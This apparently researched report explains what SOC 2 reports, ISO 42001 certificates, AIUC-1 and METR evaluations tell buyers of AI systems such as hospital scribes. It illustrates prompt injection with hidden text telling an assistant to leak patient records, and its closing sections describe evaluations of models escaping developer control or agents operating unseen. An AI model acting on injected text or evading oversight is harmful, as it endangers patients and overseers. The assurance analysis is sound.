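# Outsourced AI safety assurance: what vendors' SOC 2 reports, ISO 42001 certificates and safety attestations are worth to the companies that rely on them

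## Who issues the certificates and who relies on them

Outsourced AI safety assurance means relying on an outside examiner's report or certificate about an AI system, or about the company that sells it, instead of examining the system directly. Many organisations buy the AI they use, and few have the staff or access to inspect it, so they ask the seller for documents. A common one is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters. A newer one is a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (ISO 42001), the international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI.

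Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Its staff ask the vendor how often the assistant invents a symptom or a drug, where the recordings go, and whether anyone will warn the hospital before the underlying model changes. The vendor replies with a SOC 2 report and an ISO 42001 certificate, and the hospital signs the contract. These documents are common. Heidi, an AI scribe, holds both, according to an article on the company's own site, *The World's First ISO 42001-Certified AI Scribe* (Acallar, 2026). Abridge, a competitor that lists the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health among its customers, offers its SOC 2 report on request through a web page built for buyers' security reviews.

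### Who pays and who reads

The hospital here is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and the company selling the assistant is the vendor. The accounting firm and the certification body are assurance providers, outside parties paid to examine a company and report on it. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, checks that certification bodies are competent.

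Regulators play a smaller part. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) recounts how large buyers, not legislators, made SOC 2 close to compulsory. They began to require independent security attestation when choosing vendors, and the requirement spread along supply chains. ISO 42001 has no special legal force in the European Union either. A company that follows the EU's own harmonised standards will be legally presumed to comply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that ISO 42001 is not one of those standards, though a company that has adopted it will have done much of the work needed to comply.

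The vendor chooses and pays both the accounting firm and the certification body. The certification body pays the accreditation body, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page includes the standard in a fee schedule. The hospital pays the vendor for the product and normally has no contract with anyone else involved. In international assurance standards, the vendor is both the "engaging party" and the "responsible party", and the hospital is an "intended user". Writing from a security executive's perspective in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, Zeltser notes that the vendor therefore decides which systems the examination covers and who carries it out. Software companies have recently become intermediaries, automatically gathering a vendor's evidence and often referring the vendor to an accounting firm. There are dozens of these companies, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises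 of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

A SOC 2 report describes in detail the system, the auditor's tests and their results. The accounting profession's rules restrict it to readers who know enough about the service to understand it, so vendors release it only on request. An ISO certificate is a short public document, and anyone can look up many of them in an online database, but the auditors' working findings normally stay with the vendor. The hospital therefore gets a lot of detail about information security and very little about the AI.

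### Attestation, certification and accreditation

In an attestation, the vendor's management describes its system and asserts in writing that its controls work, and an accounting firm gives a signed opinion on whether those statements are fair. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, contrasts this with a "direct engagement", in which the examiner does the measuring. The distinction matters to a deployer because in an attestation the vendor initially defines what the examiner will check.

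Certification is a statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not certify anyone. The certification body issues the certificate under its own name and, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, is responsible for it. A SOC 2 report is not a certificate, though sales pages often present it as one, and the accountants who do the work do not use the word "compliance" for the result.

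Accreditation is formal recognition that the assurance provider is competent to do its work. It is optional. ISO advises buyers to check for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. For AI the machinery is young: ISO (2025) published the specific rules for bodies that certify to ISO 42001, a standard named ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO 42001 itself. Certifiers at work before then had only the general rules for auditing management systems to go by. In Britain, Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a law firm's summary of government policy from September 2025, noted that UKAS did not yet accredit the existing AI assurance certifications, and UKAS was then still developing its scheme for ISO 42001. Two hospitals can therefore hold certificates to the same standard with quite different backing behind them.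 (Readers who go to the standards themselves should know that the vocabulary shifts. The ISO definition that ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* quotes calls accreditation a "third-party attestation", a wider use of the word than the accountants'.)

Assurance also comes in two levels, reasonable and limited. The IAASB standard distinguishes them by the risk that the examiner reaches the wrong conclusion when the claims are materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the examiner collects enough evidence to reduce that risk to "an acceptably low level" and gives a positive opinion, for instance that the controls operated effectively. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work, accepts more risk and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material misstatement. The definitions don't set a percentage for either level. ICAEW's *Limited assurance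 vs reasonable assurance* explains that even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because the risk never falls to zero.

A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's reasonable assurance about a vendor's controls, and the controls themselves are held to the same qualified standard. In ContractPodAI's *2024 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025), which covers an AI service for managing contracts, they need only provide "reasonable assurance" that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. Such a report can still be worth having, but it is some way from a finding that the service is safe.

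### The main schemes

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but a report may address only some of these. SOC 2 replaced SAS 70, an older type of report that the AICPA designed in 1992 for controls affecting customers' financial statements. Companies had come to treat SAS 70 reports as a security credential.

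ISO 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", which includes an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, objectives, and a cycle of review and improvement. It applies to companies that build AI and to those that only use it. Certification covers how the organisation works and does not require a model to reach any particular level of accuracy.

A safety attestation is an outside party's statement about how an AI system behaves or how its developer handles risk, rather than about ordinary information security. In 2025, for example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts this review among the first audits at the lowest of its four proposed assurance levels. The paper calls that level limited assurance and regards it as the peak of current practice. Auditors at this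 level spend a few weeks or months on one system, have some non-public information, and are unlikely to catch deliberate deception.

PCI DSS is the security standard that the card brands require of everyone who handles payment card data. Large merchants and processors generally undergo a yearly assessment, while many small ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire. PCI DSS is well over a decade older than the AI schemes, so it has a longer record of failures to study.

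FedRAMP is the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. MeriTalk reported in *FedRAMP hits 500 authorized cloud services* that the programme had passed 500 authorised services. FedScoop reported in *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* that rules the programme finalised in 2026 replace its impact levels with "certification classes".

### Why deployers accept the documents

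The most obvious reason to rely on a certificate is that it saves time. Viz.ai, whose software detects signs of disease and alerts care teams, reports in *Viz.ai Achieves ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* that 2,000 American hospitals use its platform. If each hospital spent one week examining the company, together they would spend about forty working years, mostly on the same questions. The vendor would have to answer all 2,000, probably by pasting in the same text.

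FedRAMP was created to reduce duplicate reviews of cloud vendors by US federal agencies. Before it existed, each agency did its own review, so ten agencies might pay for ten nearly identical assessments of one product. PolicyRisk, a consultancy's explainer, describes the programme's approach as "do once, use many", meaning that agencies can reuse one assessment.

Secrecy is another reason to use an auditor. A vendor has good grounds not to show every prospective customer its source code, its security weaknesses or its model's inner workings, and each additional person given access adds a security risk. An auditor bound by confidentiality can examine this material and publish only a conclusion.

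Some organisations also rely on outside assurance because they lack the skills to test AI themselves. A hospital may employ excellent clinicians but nobody who can test a language model. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents outside assurance as a service for firms without the capability in house. It valued the whole British AI assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024, though third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. Researchers at Imperial College London found that shortages of skills and resources in government also drive demand in defence and security, along with a wish for independent testing.

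Together, these make a serious case that one shared audit is better than hundreds of questionnaires. A vendor fills in its own questionnaire and usually nobody tests the answers, whereas an auditor can ask for the logs. An auditor who sees many vendors also learns to recognise a bad one, which a hospital buying its first AI assistant has had no chance to do. Brundage and colleagues also argue that where buyers cannot observe safety, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost, and a credible audit lets the careful one prove the difference. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI and so have a stake in the conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on who offers it.

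This arrangement depends on the shared audit being good. Two thousand hospitals can save a great deal of money by relying on it instead of doing their own reviews, but if it is unsound, they have replaced 2,000 weak checks with one. The hospitals are not the auditor's clients, so they have little say in how thorough the audit is. Careful buyers therefore treat SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a starting point. The procedure in *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) combines them with questionnaires and summaries of penetration tests (attempts by hired hackers to break in) before the contract. It then adds a separate review of how the buyer has set up the product for its own use, which no shared audit can cover.

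### Five tests

The two documents help the hospital only if it has a good answer to each of five questions. For example, even a flawless audit is no help if it covered the wrong product.

1. Is the finding true? A false pass is a clean report or certificate for an organisation that does not meet the criteria. Auditors themselves worry about this. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". False passes are also at issue in the allegations against Delve, a compliance-software company.

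2. Does it cover what the deployer uses? Every report and certificate has a scope: the systems, sites, controls and dates that it covers. Caregility (2026), which sells monitoring and virtual-care technology to hospitals, holds an ISO 42001 certificate for the AI in its computer vision services, which watch for patients at risk of falling. A hospital that bought some other AI feature from the company could not rely on it.

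3. Does it still hold? The ContractPodAI report covers the twelve months to 30 September 2024 and gives no opinion on the day after. With AI the gap can open fast, because a vendor may change the model, its instructions or its filters at any time. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks".

4. Does it concern the harm in question? Abridge's SOC 2 report addresses security and confidentiality. Those matter a great deal for recordings of patients, and they have no bearing on whether a draft note contains a drug that nobody prescribed. ISO 42001 comes closer, since an auditor will look for a process to assess such errors. But Viz.ai's announcement goes further and promises hospitals "confidence in the safety and reliability" of its platform, which is more than a certificate for a management system can support without test results beside it.

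5. Does it reach the suppliers behind the vendor? The company selling the hospital its assistant may rent its servers from one firm and its language model from another. PocketHealth, a health-records company, lists its storage provider's ISO 27001 status (an information security standard) alongside its own SOC 2 audits. Corti's *Safer AI for healthcare starts here* invites developers to do much the same with Corti's certificate, so that their buyers know the applications "rest on certified infrastructure". This is inherited assurance, which a company claims because its supplier holds a report or certificate. It tells the hospital something about the supplier and nothing about what the vendor built on top. The gap can run the other way too: Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model.

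## How SOC 2 reports and ISO 42001 certificates are produced

An accounting firm produces a SOC 2 report by testing controls the vendor wrote for itself. A certification body grants an ISO 42001 certificate after checking that the vendor runs a management system with all the parts the standard requires. In both cases, several decisions the vendor makes before the examination determine much of what a customer such as a hospital can learn from the document.

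### A SOC 2 examination

The vendor first sets the system boundary, which is the software, infrastructure, people, procedures and data that the accountant will examine. The criteria can apply to a whole company, a division, a single function or one type of information, according to *SOC 2 trust services criteria*, a guide from the accounting firm Baker Tilly. A vendor with an old appointment-booking product and a new note-drafting assistant can commission a report on the booking product alone and still truthfully tell customers that it has a SOC 2 report.

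Next the vendor chooses which of the five categories the report will cover. Nearly every report covers security, whose 33 criteria also apply to the other four categories. Availability adds 3 criteria, processing integrity 5, confidentiality 2 and privacy 18. Processing integrity is closest to the hospital's worry about invented symptoms, because it covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. It is optional, and many vendors leave it out.

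The criteria are broad. One, for example, requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its systems before it puts them into use. The AICPA wrote the current set in 2017 and revised the "points of focus" in 2022, both before ChatGPT was released. The points of focus are suggestions under each criterion, and a vendor need not follow every one. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, which maps the criteria to US government security controls, used a copy downloaded in November 2026 that still had the 2017 text and the 2022 points of focus.

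Attestation rules require "suitable" criteria. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) explains that the SOC 2 criteria count as suitable by definition because of the committee responsible for them, so an accountant does not have to ask whether they fit a language model.

The vendor then writes its own controls to meet each criterion. For the criterion on removing access, one vendor might promise to disable a departing employee's accounts within one working day, and another within five. If the accountant considers both promises adequate and both companies keep them, both get a clean report. A reader who compares only the accountant's opinions on the two vendors will miss the difference.

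Management also writes a description of the system. The accountant judges this description against criteria in one AICPA document and the controls against criteria in another (Blanco-Best, *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans*, 2022). There are nine description criteria, and Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two that were then new. They require the vendor to disclose its main promises to customers, called principal service commitments, and certain system incidents.

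The vendor's commitments deserve more attention than they usually get, because the accountant judges the controls by whether they give reasonable assurance that the vendor will meet those commitments. If the vendor has promised to encrypt recordings and to be online 99.9 per cent of the time, the accountant will examine encryption and uptime. But if it has promised nothing about the accuracy of its notes, a note that includes an invented drug breaks no commitment. The vendor probably won't have to disclose the error as an incident either, since that duty covers incidents that resulted from failed controls or seriously damaged its ability to meet its commitments.

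Linford & Company, an audit firm, writes that the auditor will "many times" draft the description for the vendor. The vendor reviews the draft for completeness and accuracy, and the auditor then determines whether it meets the criteria. An experienced auditor may well write a clearer description than a start-up would, but the auditor is then partly assessing its own work.

The accountant then tests the controls, using four main techniques: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records, and repeating a procedure to see whether the result is the same. The extent of testing depends on the type of report. The practitioner reference *SOC 2* explains that a Type I report covers whether the vendor has designed its controls suitably, and a Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period. Type I describes a single date, while Type II commonly covers three to twelve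 months. Type II is worth considerably more, because a company can write an excellent policy just before the audit without ever having followed it.

For a Type II report, the accountant normally tests a sample. Suppose a vendor changed its software 600 times and the accountant inspects 25 of those changes for evidence of testing and approval. If staff skipped approval 5 per cent of the time, the chance that all 25 pass is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28 per cent. If they skipped it 10 per cent of the time, the chance is about 7 per cent. Sampling of this kind can therefore easily miss a control that staff occasionally skip, though it is good at catching one that nobody follows.

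The finished report usually has five parts:

- The accountant's opinion, normally a few pages long.
- Management's signed assertion.
- The system description, including the boundary, the commitments and the suppliers. Vendors often leave a supplier's own controls outside the audit, which is known as a carve-out.
- A table of criteria, controls, tests and results, which makes up most of a Type II report.
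- Other information from management, such as its replies to the auditor's findings. The opinion does not cover this part.

### Exceptions and controls that nobody could test

When a control fails a test, the accountant records an exception in the table of results, for example that the vendor disabled 2 of 25 leavers' accounts four days late. The accountant then considers whether the vendor still met the criterion, perhaps because another control would have caught the problem. If it did, the opinion stays unqualified. The report can therefore contain a dozen exceptions despite its unqualified opinion, and a buyer who reads only the first few pages won't see any of them.

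If the failures are serious but confined to part of the examination, the accountant gives a qualified opinion, meaning that all is well except for certain matters. If they are serious and run through the whole system, the opinion is adverse. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence may qualify the opinion or, in a bad enough case, decline to give one. A qualified report is not always a reason to reject a vendor. For example, a report qualified because the vendor was slow to remove old accounts may be more acceptable to a customer than a clean report that covers the wrong product.

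Some controls cannot be tested because nothing triggered them during the audit period. If a vendor had no breach, for example, the auditor can read its procedure for notifying customers but cannot test whether anybody follows it. The auditor then states in the report that no breach occurred and that the control's operation could not be tested. This is legitimate and common, particularly with short periods and small companies. Readers still need to judge whether the absence of events is plausible, because a company of 300 people that reports no leavers, new hires or incidents in a year is either very unusual or not keeping records.

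This limitation is a problem for AI. A vendor might promise to retest its assistant whenever it changes the underlying model. If the vendor didn't change the model during the audit period, the hospital gets no evidence about the control it probably cares about most, and the vendor may switch models a month after the hospital receives the report.

### An ISO 42001 audit

The requirements of ISO 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation that wants a certificate must meet all seven:

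- Clause 4, context: work out who has an interest in the organisation's AI and set the scope of the management system.
- Clause 5, leadership: adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it.
- Clause 6, planning: set objectives, assess and treat risks, and plan how to assess the effects of AI systems on people and society.
- Clause 7, support: provide resources, competent staff and documentation.
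- Clause 8, operation: carry out the plans, including the risk and impact assessments.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: monitor results, run internal audits and have top management review them.
- Clause 10, improvement: correct failures and deal with their causes.

The standard also has an Annex A with 38 controls under nine headings. The largest group, nine controls, covers the life cycle of an AI system, from requirements through testing and deployment to event logs. Others cover data, impact assessment, information for users, and relations with suppliers and customers. Unlike the clauses, these controls are not all compulsory. The organisation lists those it considers necessary in a statement of applicability and justifies every inclusion and exclusion. A company that only uses AI built by others might reasonably exclude several controls on development. The certificate alone does not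 show these choices, so the statement is one of the most useful documents a deployer can request.

One risk is that the hospital's assistant writes down a drug nobody prescribed. The vendor must identify this risk, judge how serious it is and decide how to handle it. It might require a doctor to approve every note and test the assistant each month against a set of recorded consultations. It must document all this, carry out the measures and review the results. But the vendor decides what error rate is acceptable. It could choose 1 note in 10,000 or 1 in 50, and either could pass if the vendor justified the figure, recorded its reasoning and kept to it. An auditor might well challenge 1 in 50, but ISO 42001 sets no maximum error rate.

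The certification body audits the vendor in two stages. At stage 1, auditors read the documents, check the proposed scope and judge whether the organisation is ready. At stage 2, they look for evidence that the system works as written. They interview staff, read a sample of risk assessments, and follow up some of them to see whether anybody acted. They classify problems as major or minor nonconformities. The vendor must fix any major ones before it can be certified, but needs only an acceptable plan for minor ones. Somebody at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

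*Microsoft365 ISO Report* describes an audit against older ISO standards for security, privacy and business continuity. The auditors spoke to "various staff members", reviewed evidence and noted that staff clearly understood the requirements in their daily work. They wrote that the audit "certifies the processes that govern Microsoft 365". An ISO 42001 audit follows the same general rules, so a certificate for an AI company rests on similar evidence.

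A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the management system, and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. If the vendor has let its system lapse, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. With a certificate, unlike a SOC 2 report, the hospital knows that an auditor is due back to check whether the vendor has fixed last year's problems.

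### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certificates that came before it

An accreditation body examines the certifier much as the certifier examines the vendor. It reviews documents, visits offices and watches audits in progress. For the document review, NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, goes through the rules clause by clause. For example, the certifier must keep authority over its own decisions and have a legally enforceable agreement with each client that covers every site within the certificate's scope.

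Many of these rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of management systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' personnel needed specific competence criteria because this is a new certification market. An experienced factory auditor knows how to trace a complaint to its cause, but may not know that a model can score well on average and badly for speakers of one dialect, and so may not think to ask for results by dialect. The 2025 rules address that weakness, but they do not make the audit a test of the model.

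Some of the best-known ISO 42001 certificates were issued before the rules in ISO/IEC 42006 were published. Anthropic had announced an accredited certificate by January 2025, six months before publication. In March 2025, Mastermind certified Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs. Microsoft describes Mastermind as accredited by the International Accreditation Service, an American accreditation body.

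Before ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers were accredited under the general rules alone. Certificates issued then still have some value because those rules already required competent auditors, and certifiers can apply the newer rules to existing clients at annual visits. Copilot, for example, has since passed another audit. A deployer can check by asking whether the certifier's accreditation now includes ISO/IEC 42006.

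### What two AI vendors' certificates cover

The vendor proposes the scope of its own certificate, and the auditors check that it is sensible. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide by the audit firm Sensiba, advises companies seeking certification to draft a statement that describes the AI roles, systems and activities under review and names the relevant departments and locations.

Anthropic's published list of credentials includes ISO 42001, ISO 27001 and both types of SOC 2 report. The list applies to its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API that other companies use to build on its models. For the Free, Pro and Max plans, and for the coding tool Claude Code when people use it through those plans, Anthropic refers readers to a different page. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a personal Pro account is therefore using a product that the list does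 not cover, even though the model may be the same one that the hospital's vendor uses through the API.

Microsoft's ISO 42001 certificates cover particular products. One covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Another, from July 2025, covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, according to Microsoft's announcement. Foundry Models is part of Azure AI Foundry, a platform where other companies choose models and build their own applications. If a vendor builds a note-drafting assistant on Foundry, the certificate covers how Microsoft manages Foundry Models but doesn't cover the vendor's assistant.

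By 2026 Microsoft had certificates for eight products, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, on the Polish technology site CentrumXP. They include Dragon Copilot, which drafts clinical notes, and its version for radiologists is listed separately. A hospital can't assume that the Copilot it bought is one of the eight just because of its name.

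Beyond these short public descriptions, the certificate itself contains the formal scope statement. Anthropic makes its certificate available through its Trust Center. Microsoft offers customers the audit report as well as the certificate, which many vendors do not. A deployer with access to that report can see what the auditors looked at, so the report is a better basis for a decision than a badge on a sales page.

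### How the audits compare with a list of AI failures

Five kinds of failure would matter to the hospital. The assistant might state something false, or work less well for some groups of patients. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that the assistant reads, a technique called prompt injection. If the assistant can act as an agent, for instance by ordering tests or sending messages, it might take a harmful action. The vendor might also change the model without telling anyone.

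| Failure | SOC 2 examination | ISO 42001 audit |
|---|---|---|
| False output | Silent in a security-only report. Tests a process if the vendor chose processing integrity. | Tests that a process exists: the vendor sets its own pass mark and keeps records of its tests. |
| Bias | Silent. | Tests that a process exists: impact assessment and checks on data quality. |
| Prompt injection | Tests a general security process. No criterion names the attack. | Tests that a process exists: risk assessment. No Annex A control names the attack. |
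| Harmful agent actions | Tests a process for access permissions and monitoring. Silent on what the agent does within its permissions. | Tests that a process exists: responsible use, monitoring and event logs. |
| Unannounced model change | Tests a process for approving changes. Silent on advance notice to customers unless the vendor promised it. | Tests that a process exists: planned changes and information for users. Sets no notice period. |

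Neither audit requires the auditor to test the behaviour in any of the five cases, for example by playing the assistant a recorded consultation and reading the note it produces. An auditor may read the results of the vendor's own tests, and a conscientious one will notice if they look too good.

Prompt injection illustrates the gap. Suppose a patient sends a message containing hidden text that instructs the assistant to copy other patients' records into its reply. The vendor's control might be to hire penetration testers once a year and fix whatever they find. The SOC 2 auditor obtains the testers' report, sees that the vendor closed each item, and records no exception. The control has operated as written even if the testers attacked the login page and did not test the assistant. An ISO 42001 auditor has a better chance of catching the omission, because the vendor must assess the risks specific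 to its AI and the auditor can ask why prompt injection is missing from that assessment.

A SOC 2 report can cover behaviour if the vendor commits to an error rate, say fewer than 1 note in 1,000 with a drug that nobody prescribed, and includes processing integrity in the examination. The accountant would then have to examine the controls meant to meet that commitment and might repeat the vendor's measurement. That would be a large job by the standards of ordinary audit sampling, because 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 notes without a single such error, all checked by someone competent. Few vendors are likely to volunteer for this. AIUC-1, a newer scheme written for AI products, makes tests of behaviour part of certification.

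Marketing tends to omit these limits. BSI (2025), which sells ISO 42001 certification, tells prospective clients that a certificate signals that a company adheres to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". An auditor cannot conclude this from confirming that a company assesses its risks and reviews the results, but can conclude that the company has a reasonable way of finding out about its problems. That smaller claim is still useful to a hospital choosing between two unknown vendors.

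### ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act

A deployer in Europe cannot assume that an ISO 42001 certificate counts towards legal compliance. The EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to run a quality management system. European standards bodies write the Act's harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal "presumption of conformity" only once the Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal of the European Union. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must then show that the provider does not conform.

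ISO 42001 gives no such presumption. In the same document, the Commission explains that it requested a new standard because ISO 42001's goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management system in the Act. ISO 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly while it pursues its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) also includes a table comparing what Article 17 of the Act requires with what existing standards supply. Article 17 requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, including the Act's own conformity assessment, and the table shows that ISO 42001 supplies nothing for this.

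Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standards bodies adopted the new standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's public announcement to 19 October. So in late 2026 a provider can claim the presumption for its quality management system by following EN 18286, but not with an ISO 42001 certificate alone.

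The labels are easy to confuse because European standards bodies have also adopted the text of ISO 42001 as a European standard. A vendor may therefore quote an "EN" number for it, but a standard carries the presumption of conformity only if it is cited in the Official Journal.

Even compliance with EN 18286 doesn't show a deployer that a system works well. It is another standard for how an organisation manages its work, although CEN-CENELEC's own announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), says it "changes everything". The Commission asked for separate standards on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity. The presumption also follows from complying with the standard, whether or not an outside examiner has confirmed compliance, so a buyer should ask who checked.

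The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A vendor that already has ISO 42001 certification therefore has more time to meet the obligations that the certificate doesn't cover.

### Why audit the management system at all

Deployers have reason to examine a vendor's management system as well as its test results, because a test result describes one version of a product on one set of questions. Between its 2025 and 2026 audits, Microsoft 365 Copilot went from relying mainly on OpenAI's models to using several, including Anthropic's Claude, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. A customer would have learned little about the 2026 product from a thorough test of the 2025 one, but a working procedure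 for assessing each new model before it goes live would have applied to both.

Management systems also deal with failures that nobody thought to test for. Suppose the hospital's assistant starts to confuse two drugs with similar names. A vendor that follows ISO 42001 properly has a way to report the error and a person whose job is to deal with it. The vendor must look for the cause, check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, fix it and later confirm that the fix worked. At the next visit, the auditors can ask for the record. A one-off test can't do any of this, and it leaves nobody responsible when the answer turns out to be wrong. Aviation and medicine rely heavily on reporting and correcting errors for much the same reason.

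I find no flaw in this argument as far as it goes.

A company can keep a management system mainly for the auditors rather than use it sincerely. Staff then write risk assessments the week before the visit, and the list of corrective actions fills up with missing signatures and out-of-date documents. Auditors who interview staff will catch some of this, but they see only a sample, and the company knows when they are coming.

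A clean result doesn't separate the two kinds of company either. Copilot's 2026 audit ended with no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement, for the second year running, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports. That might reflect an excellent management system. It might also mean that the audit was not very searching, given how much the product had changed in the meantime. (The article calls the audit a recertification, though the second year of a three-year cycle normally brings only a lighter surveillance visit.)

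The vendor's own records can give a deployer better evidence that the vendor learns from its mistakes. The hospital could ask for the last three corrective actions for wrong notes, with the cause the vendor found, the change it made and the test results before and after. A vendor with a working system should be able to produce these within a few days, with patients' details removed.

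## Attestations about how an AI system behaves

Some assurance providers do test how an AI system behaves. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents sold to businesses. Evaluators such as METR examine the most capable ("frontier") models and the companies that build them, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software. If a vendor's SOC 2 report doesn't cover whether its AI makes up drug names, a hospital has good reason to look for such evidence, but it should check how closely the tested system resembles its own.

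### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover prompt injection and unauthorised actions by the agent.

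AIUC runs the technical tests, while an audit firm chosen by the vendor collects the other evidence and writes the report. AIUC issues the certificate and also sells insurance for certified agents. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November 2026. The audit is annual, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, so a hospital can ask for a test result at most a few months old. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 guarantees a result that recent.

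Zeltser warns that some controls in the safety and society domains call for judgement, and that a vendor can satisfy them with documents rather than a test. A buyer who cares about those domains needs to see what the auditor examined.

The vendor also decides which agent to certify, much as it sets the boundary of a SOC 2 examination. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor can choose what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, so two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

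In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture, an agent platform it had built, was the first from a Big Four accounting firm to earn the certificate. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests in areas including hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. The announcement doesn't give the number of failures, the underlying model or the name of the auditor.

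Passing all 900 tests would prove less than one might expect. If they were split evenly among the four kinds that KPMG names, there would be 225 of each. A system that fails 1 time in 75 would still pass all 225 about 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect score can't confidently rule out a failure rate just below 1 in 75. The tests are also meant to be hard, so they aren't the random sample of real use that this calculation assumes. An ordinary user might see fewer failures, and a determined attacker might find more. Still, few hospitals could write and run 900 such tests themselves.

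In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the result as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). A buyer should check that both halves cover the same product, because the SOC 2 boundary might include the vendor's whole platform while the AIUC-1 tests cover a single agent on it.

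### Outside evaluations of frontier models

The hospital's vendor probably uses a language model from a large developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Outside evaluators examine some of these developers' models and risk reports. The evaluators mostly look for severe harm, for example whether a model could help with a serious attack or escape its developer's control.

Developers limit what evaluators may publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) cites commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping malicious actors as reasons. It also announces that a METR team has begun receiving "employee-like access".

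The terms vary a great deal, even for one evaluator in one year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checked Anthropic's argument about its models' motives. The largest of the four was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November.

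| METR's work in 2026 | What METR received | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Each developer's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Redact its own non-public information, or leave the exercise silently before approving any for use. No right to approve the report. |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days of access to the model, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit METR's draft. METR signed off on the final text. |
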